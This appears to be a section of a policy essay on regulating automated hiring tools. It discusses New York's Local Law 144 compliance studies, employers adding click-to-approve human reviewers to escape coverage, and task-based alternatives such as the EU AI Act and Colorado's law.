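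When a legal threshold depends on human involvement, an employer has a reason to involve someone, and the cheapest way is to have that person click to approve. Reading 100 applications for three minutes each takes five hours, while approving them at three seconds each takes five minutes. If both count as a human decision, an employer that has someone read the applications pays for almost five more hours of work than a competitor that only asks for clicks.

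New York's experience is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (just over 3%).

The low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may be ignoring the law, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool because its recruiters have enough discretion. Employers make that judgment themselves and don't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a violation from a lawful exemption.

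Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a result below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. The tools may generally select groups at such similar rates, but the published audits may not be typical, because employers that got worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

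The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement suggests that plain violations account for some of the missing documents. The city's consumer protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants who never get a notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

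Neither study counted reviewers whom employers had added to avoid the law, or measured what those reviewers did. To find out, the city could require any employer that claims an exemption to file a short explanation, with how many outputs its staff saw, how many they overrode and the median time they spent on each output. These figures would reveal a recruiter who approves 100 rejections in five minutes, though they would not measure influence. The EU AI Act partly does this by requiring a provider that considers a listed system exempt under Article 6(3) to document its assessment.

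The incentive can also work in applicants' favor. If a rule exempts employers only when the human reviewer has time, information and authority, some employers will provide such a reviewer to qualify. California's privacy regulations come closest to such a rule, although they set no minimum review time. An employer that wants the exemption must at least train the recruiter and let her see the applications.

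Banks face a similar choice after the SCHUFA judgment. PayTechLaw advises banks that don't want the score to have a determining role to show that they make a full assessment in which it plays only a supporting part, and says this may include documented human involvement. A bank could follow that advice by properly examining each applicant's income or by adding a form for an employee to sign. Under the federal judges' reasoning in October, a form should not be enough, because the legal test is how much weight the score carries in practice.

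### Every spreadsheet

Businesses reply that the law must exclude some software that helps people decide. Otherwise, a recruiter who sorts applicants by date in a spreadsheet would need an audit. Small employers would pay for paperwork that protects nobody, and regulators would have less time for tools that do harm. Colorado's legislators responded to this kind of concern. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) describes their new law as narrower and more operational, and contrasts it with treating every AI-adjacent business tool as high-risk.

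The reply is right that a law needs a threshold, but it doesn't have to depend on who gives the final approval. New York's law excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters by name, as long as they don't do the work of a hiring tool. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin likewise distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a company that makes a spreadsheet employers use to sort applicants. Unlike a spreadsheet that lists interview dates, one with a formula that scores applicants and hides the bottom half does much the same job as Workday's ranking, and the program's name is a poor reason to treat it differently.

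A law can instead cover tools based on their task, as the EU AI Act does when it makes all profiling in recruitment high-risk. An employer can apply that rule before it buys the software, and adding a reviewer doesn't change whether the tool is covered. The disadvantage is that the rule also covers tools that recruiters ignore. Colorado's test would in principle leave those out, but it requires an employer to know how much a ranking influences its recruiters. It took a randomized trial in Dane County to estimate that influence for one bail tool, and few employers will run one before they start hiring.
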